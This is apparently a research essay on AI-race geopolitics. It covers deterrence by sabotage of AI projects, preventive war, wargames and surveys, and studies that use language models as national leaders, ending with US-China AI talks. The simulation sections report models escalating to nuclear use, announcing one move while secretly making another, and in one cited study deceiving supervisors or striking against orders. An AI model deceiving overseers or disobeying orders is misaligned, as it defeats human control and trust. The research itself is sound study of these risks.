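The power-grid example is weaker than it looks, because a government that shuts down another country's grid knows that it has done something hostile. If its companies let AI write more and more of their research code, it may not think it has done anything to anyone, and developers already rely heavily on coding agents. Ambiguity can deter a state from an act that it recognises as dangerous, but it doesn't help the state recognise which act is dangerous.

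Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders could see those more easily, and A would have less need to guess B's goals, because the rule would apply to every large project. But states would also give up much ordinary AI progress. A Chinese official who wanted AI mainly for growth would have to give up some of that growth to prevent a danger that China did not intend to create.

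### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis had seen, sabotage slowed both sides' projects but stopped neither.

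In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney come to a similar view by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and the victim's surviving missiles will almost certainly get through. An attack on an AI project might fail, or the owner might rebuild elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would dare to launch one. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

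Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics judge MAIM by the standards of a different kind of deterrence. Sabotage does not need to survive a first strike, and it can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who did it. This answers the criticism based on that comparison but does not show how often sabotage would succeed.

An earlier RAND commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argued that a state gains little by giving in, because halting its project leaves it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Suppose B would value the finished project at 20 and must spend 5 to build it, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, going ahead is worth 20(1 − q) − 5 to B, so B gives up only if q is above 75 percent. If B's leaders think AGI is worth 200, q has to be above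 97.5 percent. The more B values the project, the more likely sabotage must be to succeed before B gives up, although Abecassis notes that cautious leaders might give up at a lower probability.

A could add a punishment, such as an attack on B's power grid, to make up for unreliable sabotage. But this would bring back the problem of assurance and make a wider war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state keeps racing. Threats aimed at an intelligence recursion might steer the work towards less risky methods, and money spent on protection would not go into research. This is a reasonable case for slowing a race, but it is weaker than the original claim that no power would dare to try for a monopoly.

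### Would the threat itself cause a war?

The RAND commentary's most serious objection was that MAIM would produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr repeats the argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which also offers an alternative. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, or be sure enough of its intelligence to justify starting a war. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could block an attack. A rival that accepted this would have to strike early, when its evidence was weakest.

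Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and its rivals are only trying to keep a balance. They expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

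They are partly right, because intelligence agencies will spy on foreign laboratories and prepare ways to disrupt them whatever anyone writes about deterrence. But a declared policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. A government that has publicly promised to disable any intelligence recursion will look weak if it ignores even a doubtful report of one. Either side could also claim self-defence. If China sabotaged an American laboratory to preserve the balance, the United States would probably see an unprovoked attack, particularly if the laboratory had been working on medicines.

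Miles Brundage, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, suggests a narrower role for force. He would allow a coalition to threaten it in extreme cases, such as when a state removes human oversight from AI systems doing high-risk research. But states would first have to agree on safety standards and ways to verify that they are followed. The target would then know what it had done wrong and how to comply. However, states would need a good deal of trust to negotiate such standards.

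### How likely is a preventive war?

The debate over MAIM mostly concerns a lagging state attacking the leader. Burdette and Demelash examined preventive war more generally, using a framework of variables that affect the risk and three scenarios for how pressure to attack could lead to war. They found that such a war is unlikely, but that a state would be more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

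A state that already had AGI might well be more willing to attack than one that feared being left behind. It would know what AGI could do and might have new weapons, whereas the state behind would have to attack a strong rival over a danger that was still uncertain. No such situation has ever occurred, so this judgement can't be given a precise probability. If it is right, MAIM's advice to watch for bids for dominance covers only part of the problem, because a state with AGI could attack a rival that merely wanted to catch up and describe the attack as self-defence.

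Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race. They think such a war is especially plausible if a state believes that AGI would let its rival control everyone else and the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer open war if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' best models.

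The history of the nuclear age gives some reason to expect restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither. But both would have been open acts of war. A state could tamper with a training run in secret and hope to avoid the consequences, so the low probability of war gives little reason to expect that states will refrain from sabotage.

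### What would a lead be worth?

This debate assumes that a lead in AI would be extremely valuable. James Fearon, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, argues that such a lead would give a state little power over a rival with nuclear weapons. Each nuclear power can destroy some of the other's cities without first defeating its army. AGI would change this only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

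A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to work together, and no one could test the whole plan beforehand. Even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, and the defender could make the task harder with decoys. Fearon mentions a colleague's suggestion that, if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States and Russia could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal.

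Fearon thinks perfect defence would be even harder. If smugglers can get huge quantities of drugs into a country, a desperate state might be able to smuggle in small nuclear bombs. He admits that an AI able to control the minds of generals would change matters, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be a lesser worry.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a larger population and greater wealth help against a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet American superiority hasn't made it give up its weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He says a crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of catastrophe, and the side that cares more about the outcome can win.

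If Fearon is right, China could come second in AI without losing its independence, and would have much less reason to sabotage American laboratories. Hidden goals would also matter less, because even a leading state with expansionist aims could do little with its lead. His argument has limits, some of which he acknowledges. AI could still help a state seize territory that its rival did not consider vital, or make a Chinese attack on Taiwan easier. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear ally would be more exposed. Fearon also takes no position on whether people could lose control of AI, which is the other reason Hendrycks and colleagues give for sabotage.

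Fearon may also be wrong about some of the things he says AI cannot do. Rendall and colleagues say that superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. People are poorly placed to judge what such a system could not do, although some of Fearon's limits come from physics and would still apply. Rendall and colleagues add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

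Karl Mueller makes this point more generally in the same volume as Fearon. For an AI race to cause a war, leaders would have to want to use force and then decide it was a good idea. Both steps depend on what they believe about AI, so Chinese leaders who thought American AI was about to disarm them might attack even if Fearon could prove them wrong. Fearon's argument could still help prevent a war if it convinced leaders, but a scholar's reasoning alone is unlikely to reassure officials who expect wonder weapons.

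Mazarr offers some evidence that American officials and company heads assume they are ahead and can stay there. He adds that most reports on China suggest its experts see a gradual contest, in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so no single moment would tempt a state to attack. He concedes that an obvious threshold could change this quickly.

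### Is a slow race safer than a fast one?

If false beliefs are a large part of the danger, states might be better off getting through the uncertain period before AGI quickly. In a publication with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that this period is the most dangerous because states then know least about each other's capabilities, intentions and limits. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would let rivals form stable expectations if they could observe it.

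Kreps also hopes that AGI would reduce misunderstandings. Governments and companies could run separate simulations with common rules and compare the likely effects of an action such as a blockade. Rivals could have different goals as long as they agreed on what an action would probably lead to.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. The published policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed for relaxing safeguards if competitors did so. Companies used to hold back some new models for months, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He expects military competition to create similar pressure. Opposing automated weapons might respond to each other so quickly that a war began before any leader understood what was happening. Or a state might strike because it thought a rival was weeks away from neutralising its nuclear weapons.

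Much of the disagreement is about how much speed increases the risk in each year. In a hypothetical slow race that lasts 20 years, with a 2 percent chance of disaster each year, the total chance is about 33 percent. A 5-year race would be safer at 4 percent a year, with a total of about 18 percent, but more dangerous at 10 percent a year, with a total of about 41 percent. The two races are equally dangerous if the fast one's risk is about 7.8 percent a year, nearly four times the slow one's. Kreps's argument therefore works only if moving faster adds relatively little danger to each year, or if visibility removes a lot of that danger.

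Kreps assumes that rivals could see published test results, the scale of training runs and other signs of progress. But competition gives companies and states reasons to hide these things. She acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress and its rival did not. Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models, which suggests that even commercial progress can become less visible as it speeds up. Kreps also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Many experts now expect it within a decade, so the long, ambiguous period she feared may not happen.

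States could try to monitor rivals' AI progress without speeding up their own. Satellite photographs ended the American scare over Soviet missiles without either side having to build missiles faster. But in one of the game models, evenly matched states took more risks when they could see how close the race was. Monitoring also would not reveal what a rival meant to do with its systems.

Brundage has stronger evidence about accidents than about war. Shorter testing periods show that competition affects how companies behave, but not that governments will attack each other. On balance, his case for caution is better supported than Kreps's case for haste, though her case for visibility holds even if her case for haste does not.

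### Ways to make an attack less likely

A state that wants to prevent attacks on its AI projects has options besides counter-threats. Mueller groups the options in Kreps and colleagues into three approaches.

A state can protect its AI projects by hiding them, hardening them, defending them or spreading them across several sites. It has to pay for this in advance, and an attacker can still look for weak points, such as a power line or a researcher who takes bribes. Protection can be reassuring, because guarding a data centre doesn't directly threaten anyone. But Mueller also counts pre-emptive attacks on a rival's means of sabotage as protection, and these would frighten almost any state.

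A state can also threaten to retaliate. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons and conventional forces already do much to deter a large missile attack on American or Chinese AI. They are less effective against a small or deniable cyberattack, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller adds that a threat to damage the attacker's own AI projects in return may also fail, because a state that is losing the race might gladly give up its weaker programme to set back a stronger one.

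The remaining approach is to reassure the rival and reward it for holding back. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same about a decisive loss in AI. The United States could share some technology, accept inspections or even leave its data centres open to attack. Mueller warns that a rival will notice whatever confirms its suspicions, and he argues that rewards work best when they last only while the rival behaves well.

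These approaches can interfere with one another. A state cannot harden its data centres to prevent an attack and also leave them vulnerable to reassure its rival. Sharing technology reassures a frightened rival, but it also helps an ambitious one. Mueller also points out that China may not want to attack. It might let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, American threats meant to deter an attack would be unnecessary and might provoke one.

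Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", relies more on protection and reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and prepare its power grids, hospitals and other services for attacks. He accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, so the plan depends mainly on resilience.

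RAND has since published a similar proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. In Cold War planning, "riding out" an attack meant surviving it with enough strength left to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons change. They aim to avoid disaster however the race to AGI turns out and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

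Rideout has the advantage of depending less than MAIM on knowing a rival's goals. Backup power and repaired software are useful whether China is frightened, ambitious or careless, and the United States would not have to decide which Chinese data centres to attack. But Rideout would place a greater burden on private companies, which would have to pay for protection that slowed them down. It could also alarm China, because weapons designed to counter Chinese AI might be useful in an attack.

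Rideout and MAIM also give opposite advice about hardening. Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay vulnerable, and would treat a fortified data centre as a sign that its owner was preparing a bid for dominance. If the United States followed Rideout while China expected the rules of MAIM, Chinese analysts could mistake precautionary hardening for a threat. It is probably safest to start with measures that neither hide a project nor make it impossible to attack, such as spare electrical transformers and better tools for tracing cyberattacks.

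## Wargames, surveys and simulations with language models

An experimenter can rerun an invented crisis many times with one fact changed, which is impossible with a real one such as the Iraq crisis. The experimenter decides what state B wants and how much to tell state A about it, then records what A does. Researchers have tried this with wargame players, survey respondents and, more recently, language models playing national leaders.

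### Wargames with people

In a wargame, players act as governments in an invented crisis, and organisers decide what follows from their moves. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door simulation he helped organise in the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed because it thought the carrier was now harder to attack and ideally placed to launch combat operations.

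Both teams knew where the carrier was but disagreed about the purpose of the move, so better intelligence about its location would not have helped. This is the clearest case in these games of players agreeing about a capability but misreading a goal. But it is a single episode, and the organisers did not run a second game in which the carrier did not move, so we cannot tell how much of the alarm the move itself caused.

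For RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues ran a wargame with AI and autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much their weapons did without human approval, and they used this choice to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to unintended escalation. Crewed systems seemed to deter better than uncrewed ones. Political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg later ran wargames in which military officers escalated less after the enemy shot down a drone than after it shot down a crewed aircraft.

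RAND called its report exploratory, and the report predates the current generation of language models. Its finding about autonomy settings is still useful because it shows how a signal of resolve can leave a state's goals unclear. A state might let its weapons fire without approval either because it fears a surprise attack or because it is about to launch one.

*Algorithmic Stability* covers games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organisation, ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years' experience in national security. In a randomised trial, the researchers varied what players knew about how widely a rival great power used AI in its national security agencies. These differences had no observable effect on the players' strategies.

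This result may mean either that uncertainty about a rival's AI capability matters less in a crisis than theorists expect, or that there were too few games to show an effect. If players escalated in 30 percent of games when they knew a rival's capability and in 50 percent when they didn't, researchers would need about 93 games in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even this large difference by the usual statistical standard. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that small numbers of runs are the norm in wargaming because resources are limited, and that games give players a strong bias towards action that real governments do not have.

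*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants considered how the United States should respond to a crisis over AGI, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Participants who saw an advantage in being first to AGI urged a more aggressive response. This fits the earlier calculation, in which leaders who expected AGI to be decisive had more reason to be firm. However, the exercise did not assign this belief at random, and people who already favoured tough policies may have been more inclined to think that being first would matter.

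Organisers' assumptions can also cause escalation in a game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of Intelligence Rising, a game about AI and geopolitics, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made.

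To make that ruling, the moderator had to assume something about China's goals. A moderator who thought that China mainly wanted technological independence could have had Beijing invest heavily in Huawei instead. The session therefore shows how players behave once they are told that an export ban makes an invasion more likely, but it is not evidence that a ban has that effect. Across sessions of the game, all teams have tended to accumulate researchers, computing power and data, so a team's purchases reveal as little about its aims as a real government's do.

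### Survey experiments

Surveys are a cheaper way to get many participants. Researchers write several versions of a short story about a crisis, give each version to a random group of people and compare their answers. The groups are alike on average, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the change in the story.

Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon used this method in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018) to survey members of the public and of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. In some versions of the story, a foreign leader made a public threat or mobilised troops. Both acts made the legislators and the public see the foreign state as more resolved, as the theory of costly signals predicts. But the legislators differed a good deal in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy and not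 on their military or political experience.

Those signals were about resolve. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, came closer to the problem of goals. Its two survey experiments about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tested whether costly concessions by Iran would reassure the American public. The concessions mainly reassured people who already distrusted Iran least, so they increased disagreement among Americans.

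For example, suppose one official puts the chance that China is expansionist at 30 percent and another at 70 percent. China then opens a data centre to inspectors. The first official thinks security seekers are four times as likely as expansionists to do this, and lowers the estimate to about 10 percent. The second thinks both types are equally likely to do it, and stays at 70 percent. The gap between their estimates has grown from 40 to 60 points, although both reasoned correctly from their beliefs about the signal.

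Asking people to imagine the other side's point of view may not solve this. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek (2024) ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States. They found evidence of the thinking behind the security dilemma in both publics, but also that taking the rival's perspective can backfire. An American who imagines Beijing's point of view and concludes that China wants something the United States cannot accept will become more afraid as a result.

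Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz (2025) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to judge a nuclear threat in a scenario where Russia has invaded Estonia. Both groups tended to find the threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because leaders would then have less chance to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous. An automated threat also does little to assure the target that complying will prevent an attack, because the system could malfunction and attack anyway.

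None of these surveys included a question about what a rival wanted from AI. Respondents read a short text and answered once, without an opponent who could reply or colleagues to argue with. Surveys are good at showing how people interpret a single act, but they can't show whether one misreading leads to another and escalates a crisis.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run the same crisis hundreds of times with language models and read the models' stated reasons for each move. An early example is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons.

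All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern, which may be the more worrying finding for anyone who wants to use such a model as an adviser. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar results by Xu and colleagues (2025) with 12 newer models. Some of those models deceived their supervisors or launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent this behavior.

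The set-up can make a large difference, however. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) added two simple, non-technical interventions to the design of an earlier wargame study and found much less escalation. A model's high rate of escalation may therefore be specific to one set of instructions, and a small change to those instructions may remove it.

Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had more than a hundred national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models play the same crisis separately. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling the models what kind of people the players were made no significant difference to the results, even with descriptions as extreme as "pacifist" and "aggressive sociopath". If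 models barely distinguish between a pacifist and a sociopath, they are poor substitutes for leaders who have to judge whether a rival is frightened or ambitious.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of signals between models. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One power had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader who was willing to take risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

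In each turn, a model assessed the situation and then predicted its rival's next move. It announced an intended move and privately chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen move with a more aggressive one, and only the side that made the move knew it was an accident.

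| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons (share of its games) | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike (share of its games) | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Full nuclear war was much rarer and happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a smaller escalation that an accident turned into full nuclear war.

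The models made the move they had announced about 70 percent of the time on average. Claude and GPT-5.2 did so in 72 to 75 percent of cases, and Gemini in only half. When Claude's moves were low on the scale of escalation, they matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. In the middle of the scale it went further than announced in 70 percent of moves, and near the top in 60 percent. A rival that judged Claude by its early record would have trusted its announcements at higher levels of escalation, where Claude usually exceeded them. The rivals could see this record but did not adapt.

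GPT-5.2 attributed the gap between Claude's words and actions to poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 projected its own preference for restraint onto Claude, and so did not consider that Claude might be deliberately going further than it had signaled. People make the same kind of error when they assume a rival shares their priorities.

The opposite error had worse consequences. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning on the 11th turn. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not carried it out, and Claude inferred that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In games without a deadline, it had stayed restrained even while losing. A player's restraint when it has time left therefore may not show what it will do when it is about to lose for good. A Chinese or American analyst who tries to infer a rival's goals from ten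 quiet years of competition has the same problem.

Threats mostly failed. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 moves at the nuclear level, and the figure fell to 18 percent once a side had used tactical weapons or gone further. The models never chose any of the eight options for making a concession, although they sometimes reduced their level of violence. Payne argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side generally believed the other's threats, yet nuclear use began by the fourth turn. Deterrence theory can explain this result, because a player could expect to lose if it yielded and so had no assurance that backing down would protect it.

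Payne had only 21 games, and the deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the stories. No people played the same games, so the tournament can't be used to estimate how much more aggressive the models were than officials would have been. Newer models have also replaced all three.

### The same model with different rules

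Later studies show how much these results depend on the set-up. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended one of five options, from no escalation to the use of nuclear force. The researchers varied which country was making the decision and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

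Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A researcher who asked each question only once could have reached quite different conclusions about the same model.

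*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much starker situation, in which a model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against an opponent that could not retaliate. In the prompt, Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. He tested nine models in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario.

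GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, so its results can be compared directly.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision in a crisis, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | A long game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Last round, told to win, opponent defenceless, English prompt | 100% of runs |

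Part of the difference comes from the units. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn would use them at least once in about 36 percent of games lasting 22 turns, the average length without a deadline. The 17 percent in Payne's open-ended games is therefore compatible with the low rate that Jensen and colleagues found. The rate in the deadline games is too high to be compatible, because those games lasted about 11 turns on average, and a 2 percent chance per turn would lead to nuclear use in only about 20 percent of them.

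Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's decisions. Touchent found that when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. With the English prompt, telling the model to do all its reasoning in English raised the figure to 93 percent, while telling it to reason in Japanese gave 37 percent. The governments' goals were the same in all these runs, so a wargamer who tested only one version could have mistaken an effect of wording for a fact about strategy.

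### Changing the goal

League and Dawson come closest to testing the effect of goals. Their players were AI models in charge of two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long border dispute. At first the models set their own aims, and they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two countries again found ways out of the crisis, without nuclear demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the countries used nuclear weapons.

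Adding the objective changed the results a great deal, while adding weapons had little effect. A theory based on motives would predict this, and it resembles Mazarr and colleagues' finding, from real cases, that an aggressor's motives matter most. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. In a hypothetical test with three runs of each of two versions, nuclear war might follow in all three runs with the objective and in none without it. If the objective had no effect and three of the six runs were going to end in nuclear war anyway, that split would still occur by chance one time in 20.

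League and Dawson use the result to question a common explanation for why models act aggressively. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had argued that models learn to escalate from training texts full of deterrence theory and the logic of nuclear war. League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes instead from the objectives in the game, though they say they did too few runs to settle the matter. They also let the models describe their moves freely, while Payne had his choose from a list, and they don't know which of these differences mattered.

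Objectives seem to explain only part of the models' behavior. Every model in Touchent's study had the same instruction to win, but in the scenario where a launch was unnecessary, GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. This difference probably comes from their training.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, objects more broadly to using language models in open-ended wargames. The same kind of model may play a country and also decide what the country's moves achieve. If that model tends to describe crises in warlike terms, it can escalate the conflict when it decides outcomes, even if the players are cautious. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering" and of models that lack strategic imagination, and argues that no such game should inform policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. For now, Matlin thinks these games should be used to stress-test the models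 themselves.

Payne's tournament is good evidence that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be aggressive in another, which matters if officials ask models for advice. It is much weaker evidence about what Xi Jinping or an American president would do.

### Where the designs agree and clash

In the wargames, surveys and simulations, people and models interpreted signals through what they already believed. The Americans meant their position to show restraint, but the Chinese team saw it as an attack position. The Americans who most distrusted Iran were the hardest to reassure, and GPT-5.2 mistook a deliberate strategy for a lack of control. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is fairly strong support for the historical finding that costly signals often fail to persuade. The calculations in the section on deterrence theory therefore probably overstate how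 much two rivals would learn from the same act.

Beliefs about the stakes also seem to affect aggression in more than one type of study. Participants in RAND's AGI exercise were more aggressive if they saw an advantage in being first, and GPT-5.2 was more aggressive when a deadline made defeat final. These results suggest that talk of a decisive finish line in AI could itself be dangerous. The evidence is tentative, because the participants chose their own beliefs and the deadlines came with different stories.

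The results on threats appear to conflict. In the surveys, costly signals made a state look more resolved, and an automated threat was more persuasive than an ordinary one. In Payne's games, threats usually led to counter-escalation. Most of this difference probably comes from what the researchers measured. The surveys of costly signals asked whether people believed the other side would stand firm, and a player can believe that and still refuse to give in. The models' refusal to make any concession is harder to reconcile with human behaviour, because leaders do sometimes concede, as Khrushchev did when he withdrew Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962.

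### Separating doubt about goals from doubt about capability

None of the studies described here varies uncertainty about a rival's goals separately from uncertainty about its capability. CSIS varied what players knew about capability. League and Dawson varied Red's weapons and then its objective, but not how sure Blue was of that objective. Payne's players faced opponents with different dispositions, but he did not compare players who knew an opponent's disposition with players who had to guess. The surveys mostly varied the signal.

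A suitable experiment would need at least four groups. Suppose the players run state A and must respond to an AI project in state B. The table shows what each group would hear in its briefing.

| | B's capability is known | B's capability is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **B's goal is known** | B is six months behind and wants parity | B may be behind or ahead, and wants parity |
| **B's goal is uncertain** | B is six months behind and may want parity or dominance | B may be behind or ahead, and may want parity or dominance |

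The groups in the top row would also need a version in which B wants dominance. Otherwise the experiment would confuse the effect of uncertainty with the effect of thinking B might want dominance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that players threaten B in 20 percent of games when they know it wants parity and in 70 percent when they know it wants dominance. If players who think the two goals equally likely made threats in 45 percent of games, the average of 20 and 70, uncertainty would have had no effect of its own. If they made threats in 60 percent, uncertainty would have added 15 percentage points. The same correction applies to capability.

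Language models could play thousands of these games cheaply. Researchers would first have to show that the models respond to B's goal when they know it, since the models that Lamparth and colleagues tested barely responded to the players' characters. Researchers would also have to let players ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues note that their list of options left out such requests, private signals and conditional offers. When they let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions, 14 of the 24 answers about arms control did so, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation. A player who doesn't know what a rival wants would often have good reason to ask a question or make a conditional offer before making a threat.

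A survey of American and Chinese officials would be the cheapest version with people. Researchers could give each official one of the briefings and ask whether to ignore the project, match it, threaten B or open talks. Wargames with teams from both countries would show how the other side reacted to that choice, but a full set would need hundreds of games. It would be more practical to find the largest effects in the survey and test only those in games.

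## Signals, promises and talks between the United States and China

Real governments can question a rival before threatening it, and the United States and China have done so to a limited extent on AI since 2024. They have affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, and have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. These steps are voluntary, and neither side can check whether the other keeps to them. They reveal little about either government's goals, but they could still prevent a war that nobody wants.

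### From Lima to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, so only China's commitment was new. The 2022 promise also covered the steps that inform a nuclear decision, but the Lima statement did not. The Lima wording would therefore allow an AI system to assess whether an incoming attack was real and draw up the options, and a leader with ten minutes to decide might accept its advice without question.

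AI came up again in trade talks between Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). American officials proposed a dialogue through which the two countries could notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency". Less than two weeks earlier, he had warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

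Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and the incident channel in Washington later that week, and the next round of talks is due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts the New York talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials have therefore led the work so far, although soldiers and diplomats would have to manage most crises. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications.

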